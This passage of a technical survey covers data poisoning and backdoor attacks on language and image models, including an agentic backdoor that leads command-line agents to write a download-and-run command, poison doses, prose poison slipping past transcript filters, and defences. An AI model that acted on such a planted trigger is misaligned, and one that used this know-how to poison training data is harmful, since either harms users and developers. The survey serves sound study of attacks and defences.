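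The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the victim trains the model. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% for all three dataset sizes. But with the smallest dataset, reducing the size of the training steps to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When Llama saw all the poisoned examples first, a long run of clean ones afterwards almost erased the backdoor.

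### What a gibberish backdoor can show

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse them. Gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour, because the model only has to recognise the trigger and stop writing sensibly, and any nonsensical tokens will do. An attacker who wants a specific false claim or a working command needs much more precision, so 250 documents may not be enough.

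The gibberish experiments also ended before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers tested a simplified version of that training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. This training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and, with at least 100 examples, to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test was easy for the defender because the examples taught the model to avoid what the backdoor made it do. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would be unlikely to choose those examples.

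### A backdoor that survives training into an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line, through fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

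One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after deployment. In tests, paths that did not appear in the poison worked as well as paths that did.

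The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the command, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request. They argue that one success in 32 is the relevant measure because an attacker gets many chances.

| Parameters | Company path: at least one answer in 32 | Company path: single answer | Rare string: at least one answer in 32 | Rare string: single answer |
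|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company path, the three results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of request, which makes their results hard to compare. The requests with a company path asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a program can be a natural way to do that. The requests with the rare string were unrelated tasks such as searching files, and the researchers excluded downloads and installations. On these tasks, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was missing. The researchers do not describe a control that used the setup requests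 with the company's name removed, so some of the success with company paths could come from the type of request.

Poison written as ordinary prose was much more effective than poison written as sample conversations. The results in the table come from prose documents that state the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. When the poison consisted of conversations in which an assistant wrote the command, the attack on the largest model succeeded only 3.2% of the time with company paths. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a learned way of replying more easily than a learned fact. A filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the more effective prose documents.

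They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the command, and did not run the command. Whether such a command does harm depends on the software around the model. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a backdoored model cannot contact an attacker if it runs on a machine without network access.

### How few documents the agent backdoor needs

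A share of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses, with a single training run for each. The table shows how often the rare string produced the command in at least one of 32 answers. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
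| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With company paths, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 had none on the two smaller models. The results for 50,000 documents are very uneven. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8%, five times its average with 500,000 documents, although it also trained on a smaller amount of clean text in this run. One run per dose is too few to show how the success rate depends on the number of documents.

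The failure with 250 documents contradicts Souly and colleagues' result less directly than it seems to, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200 tokens, so the closest match is their dose of 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That dose produced the command in 0% to 1.4% of tests. A similar number of poisoned tokens was therefore enough to produce gibberish reliably before further training, but not to produce a command reliably after it.

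### Count or percentage?

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with questions and answers that favoured one product over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The poisoned text contained no trigger. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped names, and recorded how often it assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. They also fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and conversations, then tested them again.

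They varied the percentage of poison and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. Some pairs of models were therefore trained on almost the same number of poisoned tokens but very different percentages. The last two columns give the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
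|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect followed the number of poisoned tokens closely, even though the percentages differed by a factor of ten.

Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in this experiment, as they did in half of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. Larger models may learn faster from each example, which would hide any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and added clean data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

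In the earlier classifier with ten inputs, clean examples left the trigger's weight unchanged, which suggests why extra clean data might not dilute a backdoor. Extra clean data can dilute an attack on general quality, because every clean example trains the model to do the opposite of what the poison trains it to do. Halder and colleagues accordingly describe the loss of quality on clean inputs as a power law in the share of training data that is poisoned, with no fixed number of documents at which the damage begins.

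The amount of poison needed depends on the attack. Three images can cause one error, 250 long documents can make a model output gibberish, and 2,500 short ones are too few for a reliable command-line backdoor. But if the number needed for a given attack stays roughly constant as datasets grow, larger datasets make the attack easier, because they draw on more places where an outsider can publish.

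### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to carry out the attack after clean training, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the attack's effect. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The table above shows the same difference between models that had seen equal amounts of poison.

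The behaviours are very different. Graf and colleagues changed a general preference that affects answers to ordinary questions. Clean instruction tuning also changes those answers, so it can easily disturb the preference. Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that rarely or never appears in the clean data, so later training is less likely to change it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. Neither group tested the other's behaviour, so this explanation is a conjecture.

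The two experiments also used different amounts of poison. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, every model was trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, a 0.1% share of poison came to 2.6 million tokens for the smallest model and 52 million for the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest but kept less of the effect, so a lack of poison cannot explain the decline.

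The two measures also respond differently to a weak effect. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given sentences, which can reveal a slight preference that would rarely change what the model writes. Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if at least one of 32 answers contained the command, so a modest chance per answer produces a high success rate. They also could not calculate how much of the backdoor survived, because a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to answer requests in the agent's format. For the 4-billion-parameter model and company paths, the success rate was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.7% at the end of training.

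The two sets of models overlap in size only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. In that range, with 0.1% poison, the remaining shift in Graf and colleagues' models rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points as size increased. The decline they report comes mostly from models smaller than any Hu and colleagues trained.

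## How does a backdoor differ from the other three attacks?

Suppose four attackers each want a sign-reading model to mistake a stop sign for "speed limit 80". The first intercepts a photograph on its way to the model and slightly changes its pixels. The second uses the model to compute a patch that works on any stop sign, and sticks it on one. The third contributes altered pictures of speed-limit signs to the training data, so that the trained model misreads one particular, unaltered photograph of a stop sign. The fourth, the backdoor attacker, contributes training pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers on them, labels those pictures "speed limit 80", and later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

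| | Adversarial example | Universal perturbation or patch | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After deployment | After deployment | Before or during training | Usually before deployment, and often again afterwards to present the trigger |
| What the attacker changes | One input | Many inputs, all in the same way | Training data | The model, through its data, code or weights, and usually the input |
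| Access needed | The weights, queries or a similar model | The same, usually with sample images | Some of the training data | Some of the training data, the code, the training process or the stored model |
| Chosen or computed pattern | Computed for each input | Computed once for many inputs | No pattern at deployment; the poisons may be computed | Usually chosen, sometimes computed |
| Inputs affected | The altered input | Most inputs that carry the pattern | All inputs, a group or a single one, depending on the goal | Inputs that contain the trigger |
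| Clean accuracy afterwards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower after availability poisoning, nearly unchanged after targeted poisoning | Usually nearly unchanged |

The entries describe typical attacks, and several have exceptions.

### Is a trigger arbitrary?

Gao and colleagues suggest viewing a universal patch as a "ghost" backdoor, because it has much the same effect as a trigger but works on a model that nobody has tampered with. They say that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model, and that triggers succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer.

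A backdoor attacker can choose the pattern because training then adjusts the model's weights to respond to it. Someone who attacks a finished model has to search for a pattern it already responds to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe both kinds of pattern as features that lead the model to give a certain answer, but a backdoor attacker introduces the feature instead of finding it.

A planted feature can be much smaller than a universal adversarial pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's one-pixel trigger worked on ImageNet photographs, and their comparison table lists no universal adversarial pattern that is similarly small. A planted feature can also switch the model to a different task. An adversarial pattern has done this too, but it covered almost 90% of the image.

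Some backdoor attackers nevertheless compute the trigger. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack called TrojanNN, in which the attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position, such as a logo in one corner. The attacker then computes pixel values that activate neurons ordinary images rarely activate, and retrains the model to respond to the resulting trigger. Retraining can shift the model's response to other neurons, so the trigger may no longer be the best one.

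Pang and colleagues fixed this by alternately adjusting the trigger and the model. On traffic signs, with a trigger that was 70% transparent and two-fifths as wide as the image, their version's success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. An attacker can use an arbitrary trigger, but a computed one can be fainter or smaller for the same success rate.

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires a different change to each input instead of a fixed pattern, because a valid signature depends on the rest of the input. Under their definition, a backdoor includes a procedure that takes an input and a secret key and returns a nearby input with a different classification. If the model classified the original correctly, the new input is an adversarial example.

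Anyone with enough access to a model can search for ordinary adversarial examples, but only someone with the backdoor's key can feasibly find the ones it creates. If a classifier had no adversarial examples, an attacker could make a backdoored copy in which every input has one, and no efficient test that only queries the two models could tell them apart.

When an attacker computes the trigger, it may be unclear whether the tampering did anything. *BackWeak* (2025) raises this question about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Earlier attacks in this setting used triggers that resemble universal perturbations, possibly without testing them on clean models. If such a trigger fools a clean model on 80% of inputs and the tampered model on 95%, the tampering accounts for only 15 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's one-pixel trigger did not produce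 the attacker's answer in the clean model, so the tampering accounts for its effect.

### Is a trigger more reliable than a patch?

Published success rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the stickers in *BadNets* both reached about 94%, but the first figure includes any change of label, while the second includes only changes to the label the attacker chose. A chosen label is harder to achieve, so the comparison favours the trigger, as Gao and colleagues suggest.

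The advantage depends on how well the model has learned the trigger. In *PatchBackdoor*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023) used data poisoning to plant ordinary backdoors in three networks on each of three datasets. The triggers succeeded in 76% to 94% of cases with 5% of the training data poisoned, and in 89% to 97% with 10% poisoned. Their own attack, which uses a computed patch on an unmodified network, succeeded in 93% to 99% of cases, but the patch took up a large strip of the image.

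Gao and colleagues also consider triggers to be more robust than patches to changes in viewpoint and lighting, since the attacker can choose the most convenient object as the trigger. A pair of glasses is easier to reproduce in front of a camera than a precise pattern of colours. But an attacker can optimise a patch over many angles and sizes, and a trigger works only in conditions where the model has learned to recognise it.

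Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch but in a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker must modify the model and not just observe it. This is a fair objection if the attacker can study the finished model. However, someone who adds pictures to a public dataset may never have access to that model, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack through the training code does not require it either. A universal patch, by contrast, has to be computed on the target or on a similar model. Which attack is easier therefore depends on what the attacker has access to.

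### Does a backdoor leave accuracy unchanged?

Gao and colleagues contrast backdoors with conventional poisoning, which is noticeable because it lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning does not fit this contrast because it can lower accuracy only slightly. When Pang and colleagues retrained networks to misclassify one chosen, unaltered image with at least 75% confidence, average accuracy on other images fell by 0.11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on traffic signs, 1.53 on photographs of skin lesions and 2.44 on a subset of ImageNet. Requiring 90% confidence raised the largest drop to 3.83 points.

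Backdoors can also reduce accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the accuracy of a ResNet50 network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 97.2% to 85.2% with a backdoor planted through 10% poisoned data. A VGG16 network on Caltech photographs fell from 91.0% to 76.4%, while a MobileNet network on the same photographs lost less than half a point. The baselines were the original pretrained networks, so differences in training could explain part of the larger drops.

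Whether such a model still counts as backdoored depends on the definition. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as one that forces a chosen behaviour on certain inputs, "possibly" while the system behaves normally on others. High clean accuracy helps the attacker avoid detection, but this definition does not require it.

Gao and colleagues also describe conventional poisoning as untargeted and backdoors as usually targeted. *CUBA* (2025) presents a partly untargeted backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model gives a random wrong answer from a range of classes that the attacker set in advance.

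### Who has to supply the trigger?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training data, by tampering with the code, the weights or the compiler. These cases are exceptions to the rule stated by Vassilev and colleagues that only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and deployed inputs.

The attacker does not always need to control the inputs either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a backdoor "semantic" if its trigger, such as a combination of words or an unusual car colour, already occurs in some ordinary inputs. With their Ed Wood backdoor and the company-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, the victim can supply the trigger without knowing it.

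A trigger does not have to be a single piece of input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor that activates when the victim fine-tunes the model, and another whose trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation.

A backdoor needs its trigger to be present, but the attacker doesn't have to be the one who puts it there. An attacker who relies on natural triggers cannot choose when the backdoor activates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the trigger also has to be rare, because the original task and the backdoor require different outputs for the same inputs. If 10% of reviews mentioned Ed Wood and half of those were negative, labeling them all positive would lower accuracy by up to five percentage points.

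Natural triggers also make a backdoor resemble the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which causes errors on a whole group of inputs, because the inputs that contain the trigger, such as reviews that mention Ed Wood, form a group too. In practice, the attacks differ in how easily someone can move another input into the group. Anyone can add a director's name to a review, but it is harder to give a photograph the features that define a cluster inside a neural network, and a person cannot change their age.

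### Two meanings of "poisoning"

Part of the disagreement is about what "poisoning" means. When Gao and colleagues compare backdoors with poisoning, they mean conventional poisoning, an untargeted attack on a model's general accuracy. They accept that an attacker can use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, but treat the two attacks as separate categories. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as any attack during training, with availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning as subtypes.

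Pang and colleagues define the terms differently. They call any maliciously altered model a "poisoned model", including one whose weights the attacker edited directly, but use "poisoning attack" only for attacks that cause errors on unmodified inputs. In their terms, a backdoor attack combines a poisoned model with an altered input.

The categories overlap because data poisoning is a way of changing a model, while a backdoor is a kind of behaviour. *BadNets* involves both when the attacker alters the training data. Malicious training code can plant a backdoor without changing the stored data, and feature collision poisons the data without creating a backdoor. The wording matters because someone who reads that poisoning lowers accuracy might conclude that a model with good test results is safe, when such results rule out only availability attacks.

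### One search for several attacks

Pang and colleagues express adversarial examples, targeted poisoning and backdoors as versions of one search:

min over θ′ of the average over target inputs x of [min over x′ of loss(θ′, x′, t)].

Here t is the attacker's chosen class. The altered input x′ must stay within ε of the original, and the altered model θ′ may differ from the original model by at most δ in its average answers on other inputs. The known attacks correspond to particular settings:

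- If δ is 0, the model stays as it was, and the search finds an adversarial example.
- If ε is 0, the input stays as it was, and the search describes targeted poisoning.
- If both can change, every input receives the same alteration and t is always the same class, the result is a backdoor.

If δ is set to 0 and the alteration is still shared across inputs, the formula describes a universal perturbation. A backdoor therefore differs from a universal perturbation only in that the attacker may also change the model, which makes the idea of a ghost backdoor precise. The formula describes what the attacker wants to achieve but not what they can access, so it does not distinguish between poisoned data, malicious code and edited weights. It fits availability poisoning poorly, because the limit δ rules out general damage.

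An attacker who can change both the input and the model gains more than the sum of the two attacks. Pang and colleagues tested this by alternating between steps of projected gradient descent on an image and retraining on a mixture of ordinary data and copies of the altered image. They measured the change to the image and the poisoning's effect on other images as percentages of what each attack needs on its own. On the skin-lesion photographs, an adversarial example at 20% gave the target class a confidence of about 25%, and poisoning at 20% gave about 40%. Combining the two at these levels gave more than 80%.

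A small change to the input can also greatly reduce the side effects of poisoning. On traffic signs, making 5% of the change that an adversarial example would need cut the accuracy loss on other images by about half.

The researchers explain this geometrically. To misclassify an unaltered image, the attacker has to push the decision boundary outwards until it passes the image, and every other image inside the resulting bulge changes class too. If the image moves part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be lower. In three dimensions, halving the height of a shallow spherical bulge reduces its volume to about a quarter, and more dimensions reduce it further. The calculation assumes that the boundary was flat before the attack, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular number.

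### Adversarial examples as training data

An attacker can also put adversarial examples into the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean images, then used 250 steps of projected gradient descent to turn every training image into an adversarial example. They kept the original labels and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images.

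With a budget of 8 out of 255, a ResNet-18 trained on this data classified 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. One trained on clean images classified 94.56% correctly. With the same budget, the noise from *Unlearnable Examples* reduced accuracy to 19.85%, and random noise reduced it only to 90.52%.

A network learns very little from unlearnable examples, but it learns the wrong thing from Fowl and colleagues' images. Suppose the attacker alters a picture of a dog until the first network classifies it as a cat, but leaves the label "dog". The new network learns to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies real cats as dogs.

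Three results support this explanation. When the researchers pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class, the new networks confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they replaced the original labels with the first network's wrong predictions, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, much as in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They also tested whether a new network could learn the first network's decision boundary from the labels alone, by having the first network label unrelated photographs of house numbers. Training on those photographs did not give comparable accuracy.

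The new ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images in their original form, so the clean images acted as adversarial examples for this network.

On ImageNet, untargeted changes lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while changes that pushed each class towards a fixed wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. The second method is an availability attack, but the attacker chooses which classes the model will confuse, so it does not fit Gao and colleagues' description of poisoning as indifferent to the class.

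The data poisoning attack needs control of nearly all the training data, whereas a backdoor attack can succeed with control of only a small share. When half of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for a network trained on the clean half alone. The poisoned images were useless for training but did almost no harm.

### A backdoor outside the model

Yuan and colleagues' PatchBackdoor makes a model behave as if it had a backdoor, without changing the model or its training data. It targets cameras that always have the same object in view, such as a wall or the bonnet of a car. The attacker sticks a computed patch on that object. The model then works almost normally until a trigger appears in the scene.

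To compute the patch p, the attacker solves

min over p of the average of [α × loss(θ, x ⊕ p, y) + (1 − α) × loss(θ, x ⊕ p ⊕ c, y*)].

Here c is the trigger and y* is the attacker's class. The same two tasks together define an ordinary backdoor, but here the search changes the patch's pixels instead of the weights θ. The attacker uses the model's prediction for the picture without the patch as y, so they need no labelled data. They do need to know the weights or train a similar model.

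In the main tests, the patch was a strip along the top and left edges, and the researchers shrank the original picture to fit the remaining space. The trigger was a white square next to the strip. The ranges in the table cover three networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch | Success rate with patch and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% to 94.3% | 79.0% to 84.0% | 93.1% to 95.9% |
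| Imagenette | 95.9% to 97.2% | 90.2% to 96.0% | 96.8% to 99.0% |
| Caltech | 89.3% to 92.2% | 80.5% to 88.8% | 93.3% to 98.0% |

Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, whose small pictures leave few pixels in the patch for both tasks. The attack also worked when the trigger was a change in brightness, but it became less effective as the white square moved away from the patch.

In a physical test, the researchers printed a patch on A4 paper, placed it below traffic signs, and used a model car as the trigger. The classifier classified 90.7% of signs correctly without the car and misclassified all of them when the car was present. The researchers don't report a test with the car but without the patch. Such a test would have shown how much of the effect came from an unfamiliar object in the scene.

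PatchBackdoor is an evasion attack if classified by stage, since the attacker changes only what the camera captures. But it behaves like a backdoor, with a freely chosen trigger that works only in combination with the patch. Yuan and colleagues reconcile the two classifications by treating the original model and the patch as a single new model whose only adjustable parameters are the patch's pixels. On that view, the attacker has altered the model, but anyone can reverse the change by removing the paper patch.

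### When is a trigger just a feature?

A universal patch is usually a pattern that nobody would expect in a photograph, but *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that ordinary objects can have the same effect. Adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a network classify it as a tennis ball, even though nobody has altered the training data. Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes a model more likely to classify them as deer.

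A planted trigger can look just as natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to classify pictures from other classes as cats when they added a hat. Someone inspecting the dataset would find correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, which an unaltered dataset might also contain.

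From this they conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. In both cases, the training data contain a pattern that predicts a class, and the model learns to use it. The cases differ in how the pattern got there, which the images and labels do not record. A developer with a trusted earlier copy of the dataset could still find the added hats by comparing the two versions.

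*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the idea to language models that analyse program code. It defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a cleanly trained model that a trigger-like feature can activate, and calls the resemblance to universal perturbations superficial. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US programme on detecting backdoors, prefers the term "natural vulnerabilities". "Trojan", another word for a backdoor, implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model, and a fragile or misleading feature is not evidence of such intent.

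Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Here g(k) is the average margin between models' score for an image's given label and their scores for the other labels. The image contains the feature, and the models were trained on exactly k other images that contain it. Suppose the average margin is 1.0 when the training set contains ten images with a red square and 1.4 when it contains eleven. The strength at ten is then 0.4. For a weak feature such as grass, one more image would hardly change the margin.

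To estimate these values for a real backdoor, the researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave those images the attacker's label and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then developed a more efficient approximation, which looks for the training images that contain the strongest feature and removes them.

The assumption could fail if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one instead. This makes sense if the defender wants to remove whatever an attacker could exploit most easily. It is less useful for finding out whether an attack has happened, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

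## Does a defence against one kind of attack protect against the others?

Every defence relies on an assumption about what the attacker can change. Adversarial training, for example, is designed for small changes to any of the pixels, while patch defences are designed for a large change to a small area. A defence built for one attack can also work against another if its assumption holds for both attacks.

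### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. It puts the attacker's search inside the developer's:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

For each batch of images, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With seven attack steps, this takes about eight gradient computations per batch instead of one. This training does not prove that the finished network resists every permitted change, so researchers test it with the strongest attacks they have.

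The public leaderboard RobustBench uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on this leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
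| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step projected gradient descent with the same perturbation budget as in the first row. The current leader's accuracy under attack is almost 30 points higher, but an attacker can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it gets right when they are clean.

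The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs from the adversarially trained ones. When Bunzel compared networks with the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

All four records belong to the method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It adds a step before each activation function in an adversarially trained network. The step replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average, which erases small changes made by an attacker. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

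The added step has a gradient of zero near the average, and zero gradients have misled evaluators before. One of AutoAttack's four attacks needs no gradients, which gives some protection against this problem, but none of the four targets this step specifically. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a network without the step first on CIFAR-10. The dispute is over less than two points, and no network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024.

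### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p and every other class at most q. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 norm below

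R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with a given label cannot change much. In this example, a shift of 1.16 could at worst reduce the leading class's share from 99% to 50%, at which point another class could tie with it.

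The defender has to run the network thousands of times per image. The probabilities are estimates from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. More noise can give a larger certified radius but hides detail the network needs. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was correct, with a certified radius of at least 0.5, on 49% of test images.

The guarantee is much weaker under L-infinity. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by ε produces a change with an L2 norm of about 388 × ε. An L2 radius of 1.16 therefore covers such a change only up to ε = 0.003, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image.

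### Masking patches

A patch can turn a black pixel white, which far exceeds these budgets. The defender can instead exploit the patch's small area.

One method shows the network only a narrow vertical band of the image, repeats this for every position of the band and takes a vote. If the bands are four columns wide and the patch is five columns wide, the patch touches eight bands. It can move at most eight votes from the leading class to another, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe whatever the patch looks like.

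A single band contains little information, which lowers accuracy. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, covers a small part of the image instead. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one of them completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. The procedure has two rounds:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
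2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn. If the minority answer never changes, return it. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the result. A wrong minority answer always fails the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The mask that covers the patch in the first round also gives the correct answer, which either passes the second round if it is in the minority or is already the majority answer.

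With 36 masks, checking this condition for one image means classifying it under each of the 630 pairs of masks. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. A larger patch, or two patches far apart, would need a different set of masks.

### Removing poison or outvoting it

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. In the earlier example with averages, class B had training points at 7, 8 and 9, and a poisoned point at 20 moved the boundary from 4.5 to 6. A rule that removes any point more than 3 away from its class's median would delete the poisoned point and return the boundary to 4.5.

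An attacker who knows the rule can add two poisons at 11 instead. The median of class B is then 9, so both poisons pass. The average rises to 9.2 and the boundary to 5.1, so the clean point at 5 is still misclassified. Sanitisation is also less effective against clean-label poisons, and the filters for web text described earlier let some readable poison through.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, accept that some poisoned examples will get into the training data, and they limit the influence of those examples. They split the data into separate parts, train one network on each part and take a vote among the networks' predictions. They assign each example to a part using a formula that depends only on that example's content, so adding or deleting one example does not move the others and affects only one network.

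Suppose 50 networks vote 35 to 15 for "stop sign". If an attacker adds nine examples, each to a different network's training data, and flips nine votes, the result is 26 to 24 and the answer stays the same. A tenth would make it 25 to 25, and the tie-breaking rule might favour the attacker. The vote is therefore safe against up to nine insertions or deletions.

Altering an example can move it from one part of the training data to another, which affects the networks trained on both parts. The vote is therefore safe against only four alterations, which leave it at 27 to 23 at worst, while five could produce a tie. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign examples to parts by image alone. Each change then affects only one network, and the vote is safe against nine label changes.

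The table shows how many insertions or deletions the method could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Training examples | Parts | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

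Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger leads in the vote but leaves each network with less data. On CIFAR-10, the 50 networks averaged only 56% accuracy. The proof also covers just nine poisoned examples, compared with the 500 that Geiping and colleagues used against CIFAR-10, although the ensemble may resist more than nine.

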